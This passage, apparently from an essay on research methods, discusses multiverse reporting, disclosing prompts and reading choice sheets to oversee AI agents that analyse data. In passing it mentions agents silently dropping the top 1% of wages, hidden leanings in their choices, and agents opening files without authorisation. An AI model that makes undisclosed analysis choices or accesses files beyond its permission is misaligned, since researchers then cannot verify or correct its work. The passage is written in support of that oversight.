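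A rule should therefore block an analysis only when it catches a plain error, such as leakage. When a rule expresses a convention, the system could warn the researcher and let her override it with a written reason. The people who maintain the rules would learn from frequent overrides that the convention had changed or had never been widely shared. These records would also describe current practice better than a list of approved methods, but only if researchers write their real reasons instead of whatever dismisses the warning fastest.

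### Switching an option in a finished report

Several tools let readers see how a result depends on the analysis choices. In explorable multiverse reports (Dragicevic et al., 2019), a reader can change an analysis option within the text, and the sentences, statistics and figures update. In the wage report, a reader could switch off clustering and see the p-value fall while the estimated gain stayed the same.

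Boba, by Liu and colleagues (2021), takes a script in which the analyst has marked alternative choices. It generates a version of the script for every combination and shows a graph of the decisions next to the results and the fit of each model. The multiverse package for the statistical language R, by Sarma and colleagues (2023), lets analysts write the alternatives in an ordinary R notebook. Milliways helps readers trace which decisions produce a pattern of results.

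These tools can switch only options that somebody has listed. If an agent deletes the top 1% of wages without mentioning it, the report will have no control for changing how outliers are handled. *ForkSCOPE* is meant to fill this gap by extracting forks from code in a form that such tools can use.

A multiverse also grows quickly. Adding one more fork with three options to the wage analysis would raise the number of paths from 576 to 1,728. Del Giudice and Gangestad, whom *ForkSCOPE* cites, argue that most multiverse analyses include alternatives without justifying them, and that uncurated ones can become an analytic "black hole". Including many indefensible paths could make a sound result look fragile.

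Letting a researcher switch options before she has chosen her main result also creates a risk, because she could keep switching until the p-value falls below 0.05. Readers who explore a finished report don't pose this risk. *ForkSCOPE*'s viewer guards against it by showing how much each fork contributes to the variation in results, but not which way each option moves the result. The researcher can pick the option she finds defensible at each contested fork, and the system checks that her choices are compatible before comparing them with similar analyses. This suggests having her choose her path with the results hidden, then letting everyone see the alternatives in the published report. The system has not been studied with real users, though its developers used an AI stand-in for the researcher to explore some of the review decisions.

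### Publishing prompts and testing a written plan

Bertran and colleagues propose that every AI-generated analysis come with multiverse-style reporting as well as the full prompts.

A complete disclosure would include the initial prompt and all later messages, project files, the exact model and software version, and system prompts where the company makes them available. Publishing only the researcher's messages would not be enough, because an honest participant in the farm trial could have published every one and revealed nothing about the agent's hidden leanings. Even a complete disclosure would not reveal the agent's defaults, which readers can find only by rerunning the agent or by comparing its choices with other analysts'.

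Bertran and colleagues also suggest giving many agents the same published specification, to see how much of their disagreement comes from choices the specification leaves open. The wage researcher could try this with her plan before starting. If 12 of 20 agents cluster by town and eight by region, the plan doesn't specify clustering clearly enough. She can add a sentence about it and run the agents again to check whether they now agree. The attempts to reproduce 72 published immigration coefficients similarly exposed undocumented choices.

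The method can miss gaps that agents always fill in the same way. If each run has a chance *q* of departing from the agents' usual option, the chance that at least one of *n* runs reveals the gap is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.05, the chance of finding the gap is 64% with 20 runs and 95% with 60. With *q* = 0, no number of runs will find it. The finance agents, for example, never treated outliers, so their runs would not have shown that the instructions left this choice open. A colleague in the field might notice the gap at once.

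### What researchers want to check and how much they can read

Ai2's interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists, published in November 2026, give some idea of what researchers want from such tools. Ai2 grouped their concerns about trust under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A correct answer did not satisfy them if they could not inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent had opened files without authorisation. They also thought scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how they work and how to evaluate them. Ai2 suggests comparing data-processing agents' methods with established human workflows, but has yet to develop and test the idea.

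The interviews record what people say they want, which may differ from what they do. Participants in the farm trial, for example, often didn't ask about alternatives. Checking an agent also takes skill. One early-career biologist told Ai2 about limiting their use of AI while learning techniques to teach to future students. In the attrition task, Ma and colleagues found that experts more often broke the work into parts and checked the agent's output closely.

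An earlier experiment suggests that a better interface can make such scrutiny easier. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) had 18 people compare a chat assistant with two systems that showed the AI's assumptions and code in stages and let users edit them. Participants reported more control with the editable systems and found it easier to intervene, correct mistakes and verify the work. However, the experiment predates current agents, and the farm trial showed that feeling in control is weak evidence of having control.

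A researcher can manage to read every decision in one analysis. *ForkSCOPE* found about 18 decisions per analysis in the red-card data. At half a minute each, a full choice sheet would take nine minutes to read, but the sheets for all 223 analyses would take 33 hours. Longer analyses have more decisions, and someone who approves 18 rows after every revision will probably stop reading them carefully. KIberblick advises teams to settle in advance which decisions need someone's own judgement, and to set aside time for those.

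Software could help by putting the most important rows first. A simple way to rank them is to multiply the chance that the researcher would choose differently by how far the result would then move. Suppose half of the researchers in her field would add occupation as a control, which changes the estimated wage gain by 1 percentage point, and a fifth would cap extreme wages, which changes it by 0.4 points. The products are

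occupation: 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50

capping: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08,

so occupation should come first. The software can calculate these changes in the background and show her only the order, so that she does not choose an option for its result. The ranking inherits a weakness from its first factor, because the field's habits may be a poor guide to her own views. A choice that few researchers would question could still be one she cares about, so the remaining rows should stay available.

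A trial could test whether people read such a sheet. Researchers would state their preferences, and some would later receive a sheet with one row changed to an option they had rejected. The share who noticed and corrected the change would be a better measure of the sheet's value than whether researchers said they felt in control. Varying the number of rows from five to 50 would show how long a sheet can get before people stop checking it.
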